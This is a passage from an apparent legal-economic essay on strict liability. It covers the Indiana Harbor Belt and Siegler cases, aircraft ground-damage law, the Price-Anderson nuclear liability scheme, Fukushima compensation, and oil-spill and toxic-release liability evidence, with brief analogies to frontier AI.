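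Driving counts as a common activity because a large fraction of the community does it. Shavell notes that an activity can also count as common when a single company carries it on, if its effects are pervasive, as with a gas company whose pipes run under every street. He lists dams, crop irrigation, pesticide spraying and fireworks displays among the activities that courts have called common, although courts have disagreed about some of them. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, likens developing frontier AI to blasting and to keeping wild animals, but a court would have to decide whether frontier AI is uncommon when few companies build it and very many people use it.

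### A leaking tank car and a petrol tanker

On 9 January 1979, workers at a railway yard just south of Chicago saw liquid gushing from the bottom of a tank car. The car held 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical used to make plastics and acrylic fibres. The workers took two hours to stop the leak, and about 3,000 people had to leave their homes briefly. The state ordered the yard's operator, the Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad, to clean up the site, which cost it $981,022.75. The railroad sued American Cyanamid, the manufacturer that had leased and loaded the car.

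Judge Moran ruled in 1987 that Cyanamid was strictly liable. A summary of his decision, ELR's *Indiana Harbor Belt R.R. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1987), shows that he gave weight to the homes beside the yard. He also thought such a dangerous chemical created a great risk of serious harm even if a spill was unlikely.

The appeals court reversed the ruling in 1990, in an opinion by Richard Posner. He began with the third factor, whether care can eliminate the risk. In his view, strict liability is for accidents that companies cannot prevent by being careful but might prevent by moving the activity, changing it or doing less of it. He reasoned that care could have prevented this spill. Acrylonitrile does not corrode a well-maintained valve, so somebody must have been careless, whether the car's owner, the railway that hauled the car north, Cyanamid or the Indiana Harbor Belt itself. On the evidence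 before him, a carefully maintained car posed a negligible danger, and the threat of a negligence suit was enough to make companies maintain their cars.

Posner doubted that Moran's ruling would lead shippers to send chemicals around cities, a change that might still have made the ruling useful. Railway lines meet in cities, and a detour could mean a longer trip over worse track, with more accidents. A chemical manufacturer is also badly placed to plan train routes. Posner saw no clear limit to the railroad's argument either, because acrylonitrile ranked only fifty-third in hazard among the 125 dangerous materials that railways carried in the largest volumes. He added that the legal test is whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, not whether a substance is. Natural gas, for example, is poisonous and flammable, but running a gas well is not abnormally dangerous.

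The chemical industry had warned that strict liability would be "devastating". Posner replied that if care prevents nearly all spills, the extra liability would be slight. That is correct, but it also means Moran's ruling would have done the industry little harm.

Posner's main argument is weaker if courts often fail to detect carelessness. He named four companies that might have been at fault but could not tell which one was. Companies have less reason to check their valves if they expect claimants to have the same difficulty identifying who was at fault. This difficulty is why Shavell uses rail shipments of hazardous materials as one of his main examples. The safety of these shipments depends on staff training, the sealing of tank cars, the couplings and the driver's attention to signals, and a court will struggle to examine all of these after an accident.

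The Washington Supreme Court, by contrast, had imposed strict liability in an earlier case about dangerous freight. In November 1967 a trailer carrying 4,800 gallons of petrol broke away from a truck on a motorway exit in Olympia, crashed through a fence and landed upside down on the road below. Carol House, who was seventeen and driving home from an after-school job, ran into the spilled petrol and died in the fire. The haulier showed that it had serviced the trailer regularly and that even a very careful inspection would have missed the faults in the metal. The jury found for the defendants.

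In *Siegler v. Kuhlman*, Justice Hale (1972) reversed the verdict because the judge should have told the jury it could infer negligence from the accident itself. He also held the defendants strictly liable, which left only the damages to decide. He reasoned that no amount of care would make it safe to haul thousands of gallons of petrol at motorway speeds, because hidden defects in the trailer or the road, or other drivers' mistakes, could still cause a spill. An explosion would also probably destroy the evidence of what had gone wrong. Justice Rosellini, concurring, added that the haulier could spread the cost among its customers, but he would not have held it liable if another vehicle had hit the truck.

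Posner distinguished *Siegler* on several grounds. The defendant there was the haulier, which controlled the truck, while Cyanamid had handed its chemical over to a railway. He also noted that roads are full of hazards and that the acrylonitrile had not destroyed any evidence. These differences are real, but the two judges still drew opposite conclusions from an unexplained accident. Posner took it as a sign that someone had been careless and that negligence law could deal with it, while Hale saw it as a reason not to make the victim's family prove carelessness.

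Hale said little about whether hauling petrol was uncommon. He thought it was in many respects "no more unusual" than collecting water, only more dangerous. The family might have lost under the Restatement (Third), since some courts have called the transport of hazardous substances a common activity.

### How aircraft lost the label

In 1822 a New York court heard a case against a balloonist named Guille, who had landed in a vegetable garden in the city. He was hanging out of the car and calling for help, and more than two hundred people broke through the fences to reach him. According to the account Desai reprints, the balloon did about $15 of damage, and the total was $90, most of it done by the crowd. Nobody could steer a balloon to an exact spot, so Guille had not been careless, but the owner of the garden still won.

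A century later, lawmakers took the same view of aeroplanes. The Uniform Aeronautics Act, a model law that a national commission offered to state legislatures in 1922, made aircraft owners strictly liable for all damage on the ground. Twenty-three states adopted it. The first Restatement, published in 1938, also applied strict liability to flying, because even a well-built and well-flown plane might crash.

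Support for strict liability for ground damage from aircraft soon declined. By 1943 the commissioners regarded their act as obsolete, and by 1945 only eighteen states still had its rule on owners' liability. By 1987 only six states imposed strict liability, and they applied it to the aircraft's owner, not its operator. The Restatement (Second) had kept strict liability for ground damage in a separate section, 520A, but the Washington Supreme Court found no case that relied on it.

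*Crosby v. Cox Aircraft* (1987) arose from an accident in December 1984, when a plane with a newly converted engine ran out of fuel and came down on the roof of Douglas Crosby's garage in West Seattle, causing $3,199.89 of damage. Justice Callow, writing for the majority of the Washington Supreme Court, held that Crosby had to prove negligence. Fifteen years earlier, in *Siegler*, the same court had quoted the law professor Cornelius Peck, who listed falling aircraft among the accidents that often destroy the evidence of their cause. Callow went through the six factors, as Posner later did for Guille's balloon, and the two judges disagreed on almost all of them.

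| Factor | Balloon over New York, 1822 (Posner) | Plane over Seattle, 1984 (Callow) |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Yes | Not shown, since flying is far safer than driving |
| Harm likely to be great | It could have been, if the balloon had hit the crowd | It could be, in the unlikely event of a crash |
| Care cannot eliminate the risk | True, because balloonists could not control where they landed | Regulation and better aircraft let careful operators reduce it enough |
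| Uncommon | Yes | No |
| Inappropriate place | Yes, a crowded city | No, planes properly fly over populated areas |
| Dangers outweigh value | Apparently, for a recreational flight | No, aviation is an integral part of modern society |

Crosby argued that strict liability should at least apply to test flights. The Federal Aviation Administration had not yet certified the converted plane's fuel system. Callow rejected the argument because the agency regulated test flights too. He did allow Crosby to argue that the crash was itself evidence of negligence.

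Brachtenbach dissented in *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft Company*. Washington already held a wine seller liable without proof of fault if the glass it supplied shattered in a drinker's hand. He saw no reason why a homeowner should have to prove fault when a plane crashed into his house. Callow had noted that injured passengers must also prove negligence, but passengers choose to fly and benefit from the flight, while Crosby only owned a garage beneath it.

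Some other countries kept strict liability for damage on the ground. Under the 1952 Rome Convention, a treaty on damage by foreign aircraft, a victim has to prove only that an aircraft in flight, or something that fell from it, caused the harm. The operator then pays up to a limit that rises with the aircraft's weight. The United States never joined. A victim in a treaty country is more likely to be paid something but may not recover the whole loss. Someone in Crosby's position has to prove negligence to recover anything, but can then recover the whole loss.

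In his opinion, Callow gives several reasons for the American change, chiefly that flying had become safer and more common, but safety explains only part of it. His comparison of flying with driving comes from works published in the 1980s, four decades after the commissioners gave up on their act, and such comparisons usually measure the danger to travellers, not to people on the ground. A good safety record is also a weak reason to leave the occasional victim uncompensated. If crashes are rare, compensating their victims costs the industry little, as Posner's reply to the chemical companies implies.

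Familiarity probably mattered at least as much as improved safety. A 1949 legal commentary quoted by Callow compared the old view of aviation to early attitudes towards the car, and linked the decline of strict liability to the opening of civilian flying after the Second World War. People may have stopped thinking of flying as a stranger's risky adventure once they began to depend on it. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because flying became safer and more common over the same decades.

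### Should common activities be exempt?

Shavell thinks that strict liability should not depend on how common an activity is. Suppose strict liability would lead one blasting firm to train its workers properly. The firm compares the cost of training with the damages it would avoid, regardless of how many other firms blast, so strict liability should have the same effect on each of a thousand firms. Exempting common activities therefore gives up the benefit where accidents are most frequent. Shavell says that even the opposite rule, strict liability only for common dangerous activities, would be an improvement. Exempting the few people who keep poisonous snakes would do less damage than exempting all the drivers who might hit a cyclist.

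Shavell also doubts that the limit had any basis in earlier law. He read 163 American decisions on strict liability from 1938 or before, along with the main treatises, and found it in none of them. Courts had imposed strict liability for a farmer's leaking cesspool, a derailed train and ice that fell from a hotel's observation tower. He concludes that the drafters of the first Restatement invented the limit, probably because it was a simple way to keep strict liability away from useful businesses. This is partly a guess, since the minutes of the drafters' meetings from 1934 to 1938 are missing.

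Shavell found no country other than the United States that limits strict liability to uncommon activities. The leading French decision, from 1930, imposed strict liability for an accident with a delivery truck. In a 1994 English case about a tannery that had polluted a city's water, the House of Lords said that storing chemicals would not be exempt from *Rylands* merely because the practice was common in the industry. The tannery won because it could not have foreseen the pollution. England still looks closer to the American position than Shavell allows, because its courts exclude ordinary uses of land. Shavell attributes this exclusion to the fact that ordinary uses are rarely very dangerous.

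Posner and William Landes defended the limit by arguing that common activities are usually valuable to the people who do them, so strict liability would not lead many to stop. Shavell suspects that they confused an activity's total value with its value to each person. The owner of a pet snake may enjoy it as much as someone else enjoys a poodle. People can also cut back on an activity without giving it up, and strict liability can make them more careful even if they do not cut back.

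George Fletcher's idea of reciprocal risk supports the limit when people endanger one another about equally. Shavell responds with the example of farmers who burn off undergrowth and sometimes set fire to their neighbours' land. Suppose each farmer loses $500 a year to these fires and could stop his own from spreading with a $100-a-year precaution that a court could not observe. All the farmers would take the precaution under strict liability but none would under negligence, so strict liability would leave each of them $400 a year better off. Fletcher's idea also fails to justify exempting gas companies and railways, because ordinary residents impose no comparable risk on them.

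Another possible defence is that common activities benefit outsiders more, and Ramakrishnan thinks negligence is more sensitive to such benefits. But an activity can be common and benefit only the people who do it.

The best defence of limiting strict liability to uncommon activities draws on Peck, whom Hale quoted in *Siegler*. Peck wrote that strict liability suits activities outside common experience because juries have a limited ability to judge whether someone took the right precautions in them. Negligence should therefore work better for familiar activities. Most jurors have driven a car, and a common activity leaves a long record of accidents that helps people learn which precautions work. Posner similarly wrote that people have probably found ways to make an activity as common as driving safe. Shavell replies that a common activity that really is safe will fail the danger requirement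 anyway, so the law does not need a separate requirement that the activity be uncommon. That answers Posner but not Peck, since a jury can understand the precautions for an activity that is still dangerous.

Peck's point justifies a narrower exemption than the one American courts apply. The narrower exemption would cover much of driving, though not the distractions and small lapses of attention that leave no evidence. It would not cover gas mains or rail freight, which American law treats as common because they are widespread, because very few jurors know how to run a pipeline or seal a tank car.

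## Nuclear power

Judges worked out most of the rules on reservoirs and explosives case by case, after somebody had suffered a loss. For nuclear power, Congress decided in advance who would pay for a reactor accident and limited how much they would owe. It did this in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, when the commercial industry barely existed. The limit protected companies from claims that none of them could have paid, and the act guaranteed victims a source of money.

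### The bargain of 1957

Congress first planned to keep nuclear power a government monopoly, but in 1954 it allowed private companies to build and run reactors. The companies hesitated because a serious accident, though it seemed unlikely, could do far more damage than they could insure against. Insurers had no accident record to base prices on, and there were too few reactors to spread the risk or bring in much premium income. Many insurers formed a pool in which each took a small share of the risk, but together they offered only $60 million of cover.

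Manufacturers were worried too, because victims could sue whoever had designed the reactor or supplied a faulty part. In a later case, Chief Justice Burger wrote of the 1956 and 1957 hearings that utilities and suppliers had expressed "a categorical unwillingness" to take part without a limit on their liability.

The Act set the limit at $560 million per accident. Private insurance would cover the first $60 million and the federal government the next $500 million. In *SECY-21-0072*, Hanson (2021), as chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, approved a draft report to Congress that values the original limit at about $5 billion in 2019 prices. Congress left the limit unchanged for the next twenty-five years, and inflation cut its value to about $1.5 billion.

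Over the same period the industry took over the government's share. In 1975 Congress required the owners of large reactors to pay up to $5 million per reactor after a serious accident at any plant. When the eightieth large reactor received its licence in November 1982, these promised payments came to $400 million and private insurance to $160 million. Together they reached the limit, so large reactors no longer had a federal guarantee. The limit has since risen with the amount the industry can be made to pay.

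### Who would pay today

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current figures for reactors of at least 100 megawatts, which include every commercial reactor in the United States.

| Source of money | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $500 million per site | Insurers, in return for the site owner's premiums |
| Retrospective payments | Up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors, about $15 billion in all | All reactor owners, after the accident |
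| Surcharge | 5% of the retrospective payments, about $0.8 billion | All reactor owners |
| Harm above about $16.3 billion | No fixed amount | Congress decides |

If an accident does $2 billion of harm to the public, insurers pay the first $500 million. The owners of the 95 reactors pay the remaining $1.5 billion, or about $15.8 million per reactor, even if they had nothing to do with the accident. In a much larger accident, collecting the full amount from owners would take almost seven years, because they pay at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor. If a court finds that claims may exceed the limit, no more than 15% of the money can go to victims until the court approves a plan for distributing it. The plan must reserve some money for illnesses that appear later.

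Reactor owners owe nothing above the limit. Congress promised in 1975 to do whatever it thought necessary to protect the public if a disaster's damages exceeded the limit, and in 1988 it made "full and prompt compensation" the goal. The President would have to propose a compensation plan and ways to fund it. But Congress has set no money aside, and a future Congress could decide to pay only part of the claims.

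An arrangement similar to the 1957 one still applies to reactors under 100 megawatts. Their owners need at most $74 million of insurance, and the federal government covers further harm up to a total of $560 million. Several companies are designing reactors this small.

In 2024 Congress extended the NRC's authority to cover newly licensed reactors by forty years, to the end of 2065. The draft that Hanson approved had recommended a ten-year extension so that lawmakers could reconsider the scheme as reactor designs changed. Reactors already in the scheme stay covered for as long as they operate.

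### What victims must prove

In the 1960s many states did not apply strict liability to nuclear accidents, so a victim might have had to prove negligence. Congress responded in 1966 with a "waiver of defences". If the NRC declares an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the owner cannot argue that it took reasonable care, or that the victim was careless or accepted the risk. It also cannot object that a claim is too old if the victim sues within three years of discovering the injury and its cause.

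This resembles strict liability, but it applies only if the NRC finds both substantial radiation and substantial damage outside the plant. The NRC's *Determination* (1980) concluded that the most serious American accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, did not qualify. The largest dose anyone received was probably about 75 millirem, while the threshold was in the tens of rems, more than a hundred times higher. The NRC did not decide whether the damage was substantial, because an accident has to meet both conditions.

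The commissioners had reservations about their own criteria, recognising that an even worse accident could force a widespread evacuation and cause heavy losses but release too little radiation for its victims to benefit from the waiver. The consumer group Public Citizen had asked for a declaration in July 1979, and its *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* criticises the refusal on behalf of residents who later developed cancer. But the waiver would have done little for them, because they would still have had to prove that the accident caused their illness.

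Without a declaration, state law applies unless it conflicts with the Act. Most federal courts have held that the owner met the standard of care if it kept radiation within federal dose limits. The owner can therefore defeat the claim by showing that it complied with regulations, which usually isn't enough in an ordinary negligence case. According to the Hanson draft, almost every state has now adopted strict liability, which makes the waiver less important. But a claimant in most federal courts may still have to show that the owner exceeded the dose limits.

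Proving causation is hard under any of these rules, because many people develop cancer for other reasons. A presidential commission that studied the problem in 1990 rejected small payments to everyone exposed, since healthy people would receive a windfall and those who fell ill would get too little. It also rejected a looser standard of proof, which would have made the industry pay for cancers it had not caused. It considered partial compensation for people who could show a possible but not a probable link. Congress held hearings on the commission's report but took no further action.

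### Channelling, and the rules abroad

Channelling is a rule that puts all liability for an accident on one party, usually the operator. In the American version, victims can still sue a designer or supplier, but the plant's insurance pays on behalf of anyone who is liable. Victims therefore don't need to work out which company was at fault, which nobody could do after the acrylonitrile spill near Chicago. Suppliers also don't each need their own nuclear insurance. However, a supplier has less reason to make safe parts if someone else pays when the parts fail, unless its contract with the operator gives it an incentive.

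Some investors want firmer protection from liability. *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), a Financial Times story reproduced by nuclear-news, describes a plan for Japan to help fund small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama. Japanese lenders feared they might be liable for a meltdown. American officials told them they would not be, but had not put that promise into legal terms.

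The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 borrowed from Price-Anderson but simplified two parts of it. The operator is strictly liable for nuclear damage even if no regulator declares the accident extraordinary, and victims generally claim against the operator alone. Countries can cap the operator's liability. According to *Nuclear Liability*, the treaties set minimum amounts and require operators to carry insurance or other financial security, while governments are encouraged to set higher limits. Many governments add public money.

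A newer treaty, in force since 2015, lets a country draw on contributions from other members after an accident. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* estimates that this would add about $57 million after an accident in the United States, far less than the $16.3 billion the industry would provide.

Japan also channels strict liability to the operator but sets no cap, so in principle the company must compensate every victim in full.

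### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

After Three Mile Island, insurers gave cash to families who had left their homes and asked them to return what they did not spend. Some families returned money, several thousand dollars in all. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and settled a class action over residents' economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. Insurers paid $42 million in compensation and $29 million in expenses, about $71 million in total. This was well within the site's private insurance, so other reactor owners did not have to make retrospective payments, and they have never had to make one.

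The accident at Fukushima in March 2011 was far worse. A tsunami struck the plant and three reactors melted down. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had paid about ¥11.6 trillion in compensation by April 2025, including decontamination costs, according to its *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025). About ¥7.4 trillion went to businesses and ¥4 trillion to individuals, including some ¥450 billion for people who had evacuated voluntarily.

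Very little of this money came from TEPCO's own funds. In a later notice, TEPCO (2026) reported that it had received ¥188.9 billion under an indemnity contract with the government and ¥11,552.4 billion in grants from a state-backed corporation. The grants made up about 98% of the total. The state expects to get its money back, but Japan's Board of Audit estimated that this will take until fiscal 2050 at the earliest, and fifteen years longer if TEPCO's share price does not rise, according to 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026). AP (2022) reported that TEPCO expected compensation and clean-up to cost a total of ¥22 trillion.

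Although TEPCO had limited money to meet its unlimited liability, the lack of a fault requirement helped victims. In September 2026 a court in Osaka ordered the company to pay about ¥90 million to 103 evacuees, regardless of any negligence (Jiji Press, *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations*, 2026). The same court rejected the claim against the government, because the accident might well have happened even if regulators had used their powers. In a separate suit by TEPCO's shareholders, the Tokyo High Court in 2025 overturned an order for four former executives to pay ¥13 trillion, holding that they could not reasonably have predicted so large a tsunami. If victims had needed to prove negligence, TEPCO could have used the same argument against them.

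It is harder to tell whether unlimited liability made TEPCO more careful. Juraku and Sugawara found that Japanese nuclear governance before the accident encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge (cited in *Catastrophic Liability*, a 2025 paper on governing AI by Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues). Unlimited liability evidently did not prevent this, perhaps because TEPCO was judgment-proof against a disaster of this size.

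If three reactors at one American site released radiation, as happened at Fukushima, the liability limit would be $47.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. It cites media reports that harm to the public in Japan exceeded $90 billion. Congress would have to decide what to do about damages above the limit.

### How large is the subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because owners do not pay for harm above it, or buy insurance against that harm. Its yearly value per reactor is roughly

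p × (L − C)

where p is the yearly chance of a severe accident, L is the harm it would do and C is the cap.

The Hanson draft's figures allow a rough estimate of the subsidy from the liability cap. Plant owners' risk studies put the off-site economic cost of the worst accident they considered at between $6.05 billion and $56.8 billion, depending on the plant. The draft also gives a 5% chance of core damage over ten years. If that figure covers the whole American fleet, as it almost certainly does, the chance for one reactor is about 1 in 19,000 a year. At the low end, there is no subsidy, because $6.05 billion is below the cap. At the high end, harm would exceed the cap by about $40 billion, and the subsidy would be worth about $2.2 million per reactor per year. By comparison, the average insurance premium for an entire site was about $1.5 million in 2025.

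That calculation assumes that every case of core damage leads to the worst release, but the one at Three Mile Island did not. If only one in ten did, the upper figure would fall from $2.2 million to about $220,000. But owners' studies could also underestimate the harm. The draft puts the damage from Fukushima at more than $200 billion, probably including the clean-up of the plant, and using that number would raise the $2.2 million to almost $10 million. The answer depends mostly on the likelihood of an accident that the United States has never had.

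These figures also do not account for the limit that an owner's assets place on what it can pay. Suppose the law had no cap and no shared fund, and a utility with $10 billion in assets caused $56.8 billion of harm. Its victims could collect at most $10 billion plus any insurance, which is less than the $16.3 billion available under Price-Anderson, so they would be better off under the scheme. But the benefit of the shared fund does not justify capping what a solvent owner pays, because Congress could keep the fund and still make the utility liable for the rest, up to everything it owned.

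### The challenge in Duke Power

People living near two plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas sued to overturn the cap and won at first. Environmental Law Reporter's *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977) summarises the trial court's view that the cap irrationally placed the cost of nuclear accidents on only a few citizens. The court also found that the amount was not rationally related to the possible harm, that the cap encouraged irresponsibility about safety, and that victims received nothing in return.

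In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978), the US Supreme Court reversed the decision. It treated the liability cap as ordinary economic regulation, which is constitutional unless it is arbitrary or irrational. Chief Justice Burger admitted that any figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but thought $560 million acceptable because a larger loss was extremely unlikely and Congress had promised to act if one occurred. He also thought victims got something in return for the cap, since they had a guaranteed fund and, after a serious accident, did not have to prove fault. Without the Act, they might have had to sue a company that had already run out of money.

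On safety, Burger answered that the cap did not weaken the licensing process and that an accident would probably hurt the utility more than anyone else. The accident at Three Mile Island soon gave some support to his claim about the utility. Cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times what insurers paid on the public's claims. But Three Mile Island is weaker evidence about an accident like Fukushima, which harmed the public enormously. An owner that considers only the loss of its plant will spend too little on precautions that mainly protect the neighbours, such as better containment. Burger's answer therefore depends heavily on regulators requiring those precautions.

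### Do reactor owners watch one another?

Retrospective payments give every owner a financial interest in the safety of other plants, but they weaken its interest in the safety of its own. If an accident did $10 billion of harm, insurers would pay $500 million and the owners would pay $100 million per reactor. A company with one reactor would therefore pay for about 1% of the harm to the public, whether the accident happened at its own plant or at another company's. The scheme raises money well, but it needs some form of mutual supervision to make up for the lost incentive.

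American owners set up such a system in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. The retrospective payments were probably not the main reason. An owner then risked paying at most $5 million per reactor, while another serious accident could have turned regulators and the public against every plant in the country. The maximum payment is now more than thirty times larger, before adjusting for inflation, so the payments may matter more, but their effect is difficult to separate from that of regulation and the fear of losing a plant.

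### Would there have been reactors without a cap?

The industry replies to its critics that without the cap there would have been no private reactors, and so no fund to compensate anyone. Utilities and suppliers made this argument to Congress in 1957 and repeated it when the Act came up for renewal. The courts in *Duke Power* accepted that the two Carolina plants would probably not have been finished without the Act. But much of the evidence was testimony from companies that stood to gain from the cap. Opponents also argued that the government would have built reactors itself if private companies had refused, which Burger called speculation.

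The insurers' behaviour is better evidence, because they were risking their own money. In the early years they would cover only $60 million ($518 million in 2019 prices). By 2017, after decades of experience and relatively little paid in claims, they still offered only $450 million ($469 million in 2019 prices). Private insurance alone still could not cover a major accident. This supports a shared fund or a government guarantee, but it doesn't show that owners need their liability capped at the size of the fund.

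## Oil spills and hazardous waste

Chemical leaks and abandoned oil wells are much more common than reactor accidents, which are too rare to show whether liability makes companies more careful. American states have also changed their rules on leaks and wells at different times, so economists can compare how companies behaved under each rule. The evidence suggests that strict liability reduces harm when companies have to pay for it, but that some dangerous work ends up with companies that can't pay.

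### The Exxon Valdez and the Oil Pollution Act

On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Exxon spent more than $2 billion on the clean-up. Congress responded by passing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA)*, a company responsible for a spill in American waters is strictly liable for removal costs and damages. If several companies are responsible, a claimant can collect the full amount from any one of them.

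Recoverable damages include profits that people lose when oil harms natural resources they don't own. A fishing crew can therefore claim the profits it loses when a spill closes a fishery, whereas the businesses near the California gas leak could not claim for lost customers.

A 1973 law already applied strict liability, up to $100 million per spill, to ships carrying oil from the Alaska pipeline, including the *Exxon Valdez*. The 1990 Act also capped liability. The original cap for a large tanker was $1,200 per gross ton or $10 million, whichever was greater, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Oil Pollution Act*. For a ship of 100,000 gross tons, roughly the size of the *Exxon Valdez*, that came to $120 million, a small fraction of what Exxon spent. In 2006 Congress raised the rate to $3,000 per gross ton for single-hulled tankers and $1,900 for others, according to the U.S. Code's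 *Navigation and Navigable Waters*. An offshore drilling operator owes the whole cost of removing the oil plus up to $75 million in damages. The President must periodically raise all these amounts for inflation.

A company loses the cap on its liability if it, or one of its employees or contractors, caused the spill through gross negligence (carelessness far worse than an ordinary lapse), wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety, construction or operating regulation. It also loses the cap if it fails to report the spill or to cooperate with the clean-up. The Act therefore applies strict liability up to the cap and a rule based on fault above it. An operator worried about a very large spill has a strong reason to follow federal regulations, but the Act gives it much less reason to take precautions that no regulation requires. State law can impose further liability.

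Congress also wanted evidence that companies could pay. The owner of a ship over 300 gross tons must show that it has the insurance, bond, guarantee or assets to cover its liability up to the cap. Most offshore operators must show that they could cover at least $35 million, and regulators can raise that amount to $150 million. A federal trust fund can pay claims that the responsible company does not.

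Tankers spilled far less oil in American waters after the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but this is poor evidence that strict liability prevents spills. Besides imposing strict liability, the Act required new tankers to have double hulls, phased out single-hulled ones and made shipowners plan for spills. Exxon's losses from the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill would also have alarmed other shipowners even without the Act.

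### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers. BP's well then leaked oil for almost three months. The Christian Science Monitor's *BP grossly negligent in 2010 oil spill, judge says* reported an estimate that 4.9 million barrels spilled, nearly nineteen times as much as in the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

BP announced in 2010 that it would not rely on the $75 million cap, although it denied gross negligence. It began paying claims that year, well before Judge Carl Barbier ruled on fault in September 2014. He assigned 67% of the blame to BP, 30% to the rig's owner, Transocean, and 3% to Halliburton, which had cemented the well. He found that the spill resulted from BP's "gross negligence and willful misconduct", as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2015) later summarised his ruling.

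That finding would have removed the cap if BP had tried to use it. In practice it mattered more for the fines, because the Clean Water Act's maximum fine per barrel is almost four times higher for gross negligence. Breslow (2014), in *Judge: BP Acted with "Gross Negligence" in Gulf Oil Spill*, put BP's possible fines at up to $18 billion. In a 2016 settlement, BP agreed to pay $5.5 billion in fines and $8.1 billion for harm to natural resources. The payment for natural resources alone was more than a hundred times the cap. By 2018 BP estimated the total cost of the disaster at about $65 billion, including clean-up costs and fines, which the cap would not have limited.

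The victims were fortunate that BP was so rich. A small operator with only the $150 million that regulators might have required would have gone bankrupt, and at the time the trust fund could pay at most $1 billion per spill. But BP's wealth had not made it careful enough. Barbier criticised its "profit-driven decisions", which saved very little compared with the $65 billion the spill cost it. Liability gives a company the right incentive only if its managers judge the risk correctly and care about losses that may arrive after they have left. One disaster cannot show how often managers do both, so the studies of many companies are more useful.

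### Moving the danger to a smaller company

In 1973 Allied Chemical stopped making the pesticide Kepone itself and contracted the work to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and its fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The Environmental Protection Agency fined the small company $3.8 million, but it was worth only $32 by then and never paid. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) cites the case as an example of how a large company might use a judgment-proof one to avoid liability.

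Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, investigated whether companies commonly use small corporations to avoid liability. They studied work that exposes people to substances such as carcinogens, which may cause disease decades later. A small company can do the work, pay its profits to its owners and close before anyone falls ill. Changes in liability rules in the early 1970s made such diseases more expensive for employers and suppliers. Ringleb and Wiggins examined how many small corporations entered dangerous industries as liability grew, and estimated that attempts to avoid it increased the number of small corporations by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980.

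This evidence is indirect, because a count of new companies does not show whether large companies handed their dangerous work to smaller ones. Higher liability can change the most profitable size for a company, or leave room for new competitors, even if every company can pay for the harm it causes. The federal government also began regulating workplace safety much more heavily in the early 1970s. Alberini and Austin note that federal rules require larger companies handling dangerous chemicals to write formal emergency plans but exempt smaller ones. Some work may therefore have moved to small companies to escape regulation rather than liability.

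### Toxic releases in fifty states

The economists Alberini and Austin compared strict liability with negligence more directly. The federal Superfund law of 1980 makes polluters strictly liable for cleaning up the worst toxic sites. Most states passed their own versions for less serious sites. Twenty-seven states imposed strict liability in 1987 and forty did by 1995, while the rest relied on negligence. The economists collected reports of chemical spills at industrial plants in every state and the District of Columbia from 1987 to 1995, and counted the people injured. They adjusted for factors including the number and size of factories and mines.

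Their results depended heavily on how they dealt with the reasons states chose strict liability.

| Comparison | Injuries under strict liability |
|---|---|
| States with strict liability against similar states with negligence | More than twice as many |
| The same, adjusting for fixed differences between states | About 40% more |
| The first comparison, adjusting for what led states to adopt strict liability | About half as many |
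| Strict-liability states only, by years since adoption | About 2% fewer each year |

Alberini and Austin found that states with more spills and injuries were more likely to adopt strict liability the following year, which helps explain why it looks harmful in the first two rows. To account for this, they estimated each state's probability of adopting strict liability from its past spills, industries, politics and residents' education, and then used that probability in place of whether the state had actually adopted it. The estimated effect changed from harmful to beneficial.

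The size of the benefit is very uncertain. At 2% a year, strict liability would take about five years to reduce injuries by 10%, which is hard to reconcile with a reduction of half. Using past spills to predict which states will change their law is also a problem, because a plant that leaked last year may leak again under either rule. This would make strict liability look worse than it is. On the other hand, a state that changed its law after an unusually bad year could expect fewer injuries later anyway, which might explain the slow decline in the last row. The average state had only about thirteen injuries a year, and the numbers varied enormously, so a few bad accidents could have strongly affected the results.

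Alberini and Austin excluded offshore and transport spills, so double hulls and other changes in shipping could not have affected their results. Reporting is a bigger problem, because the EPA's records include only the spills it heard about, and a company that expects to pay for a spill has more reason to hide it. Counting injuries probably reduces this problem, since an injured worker is harder to hide than a leak. Alberini and Austin also adjusted for population density and membership of environmental groups, because neighbours in some places are more likely to report a spill. They had no data on pollution insurance or on what companies spent on safety. Federal law imposed strict liability in every state, so their estimates measure only what a state's own law added.

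They also found that in strict-liability states, a 1% increase in the number of plants with fewer than twenty employees was associated with 1.24% more injuries, while the number of larger plants had no clear association with injuries. In negligence states, a 1% increase in the number of larger plants was associated with 1.73% more injuries, while the number of small plants had no clear association. One would expect this pattern if strict liability led large companies to pass their riskiest work to small ones, although a small plant does not necessarily belong to a poor company.

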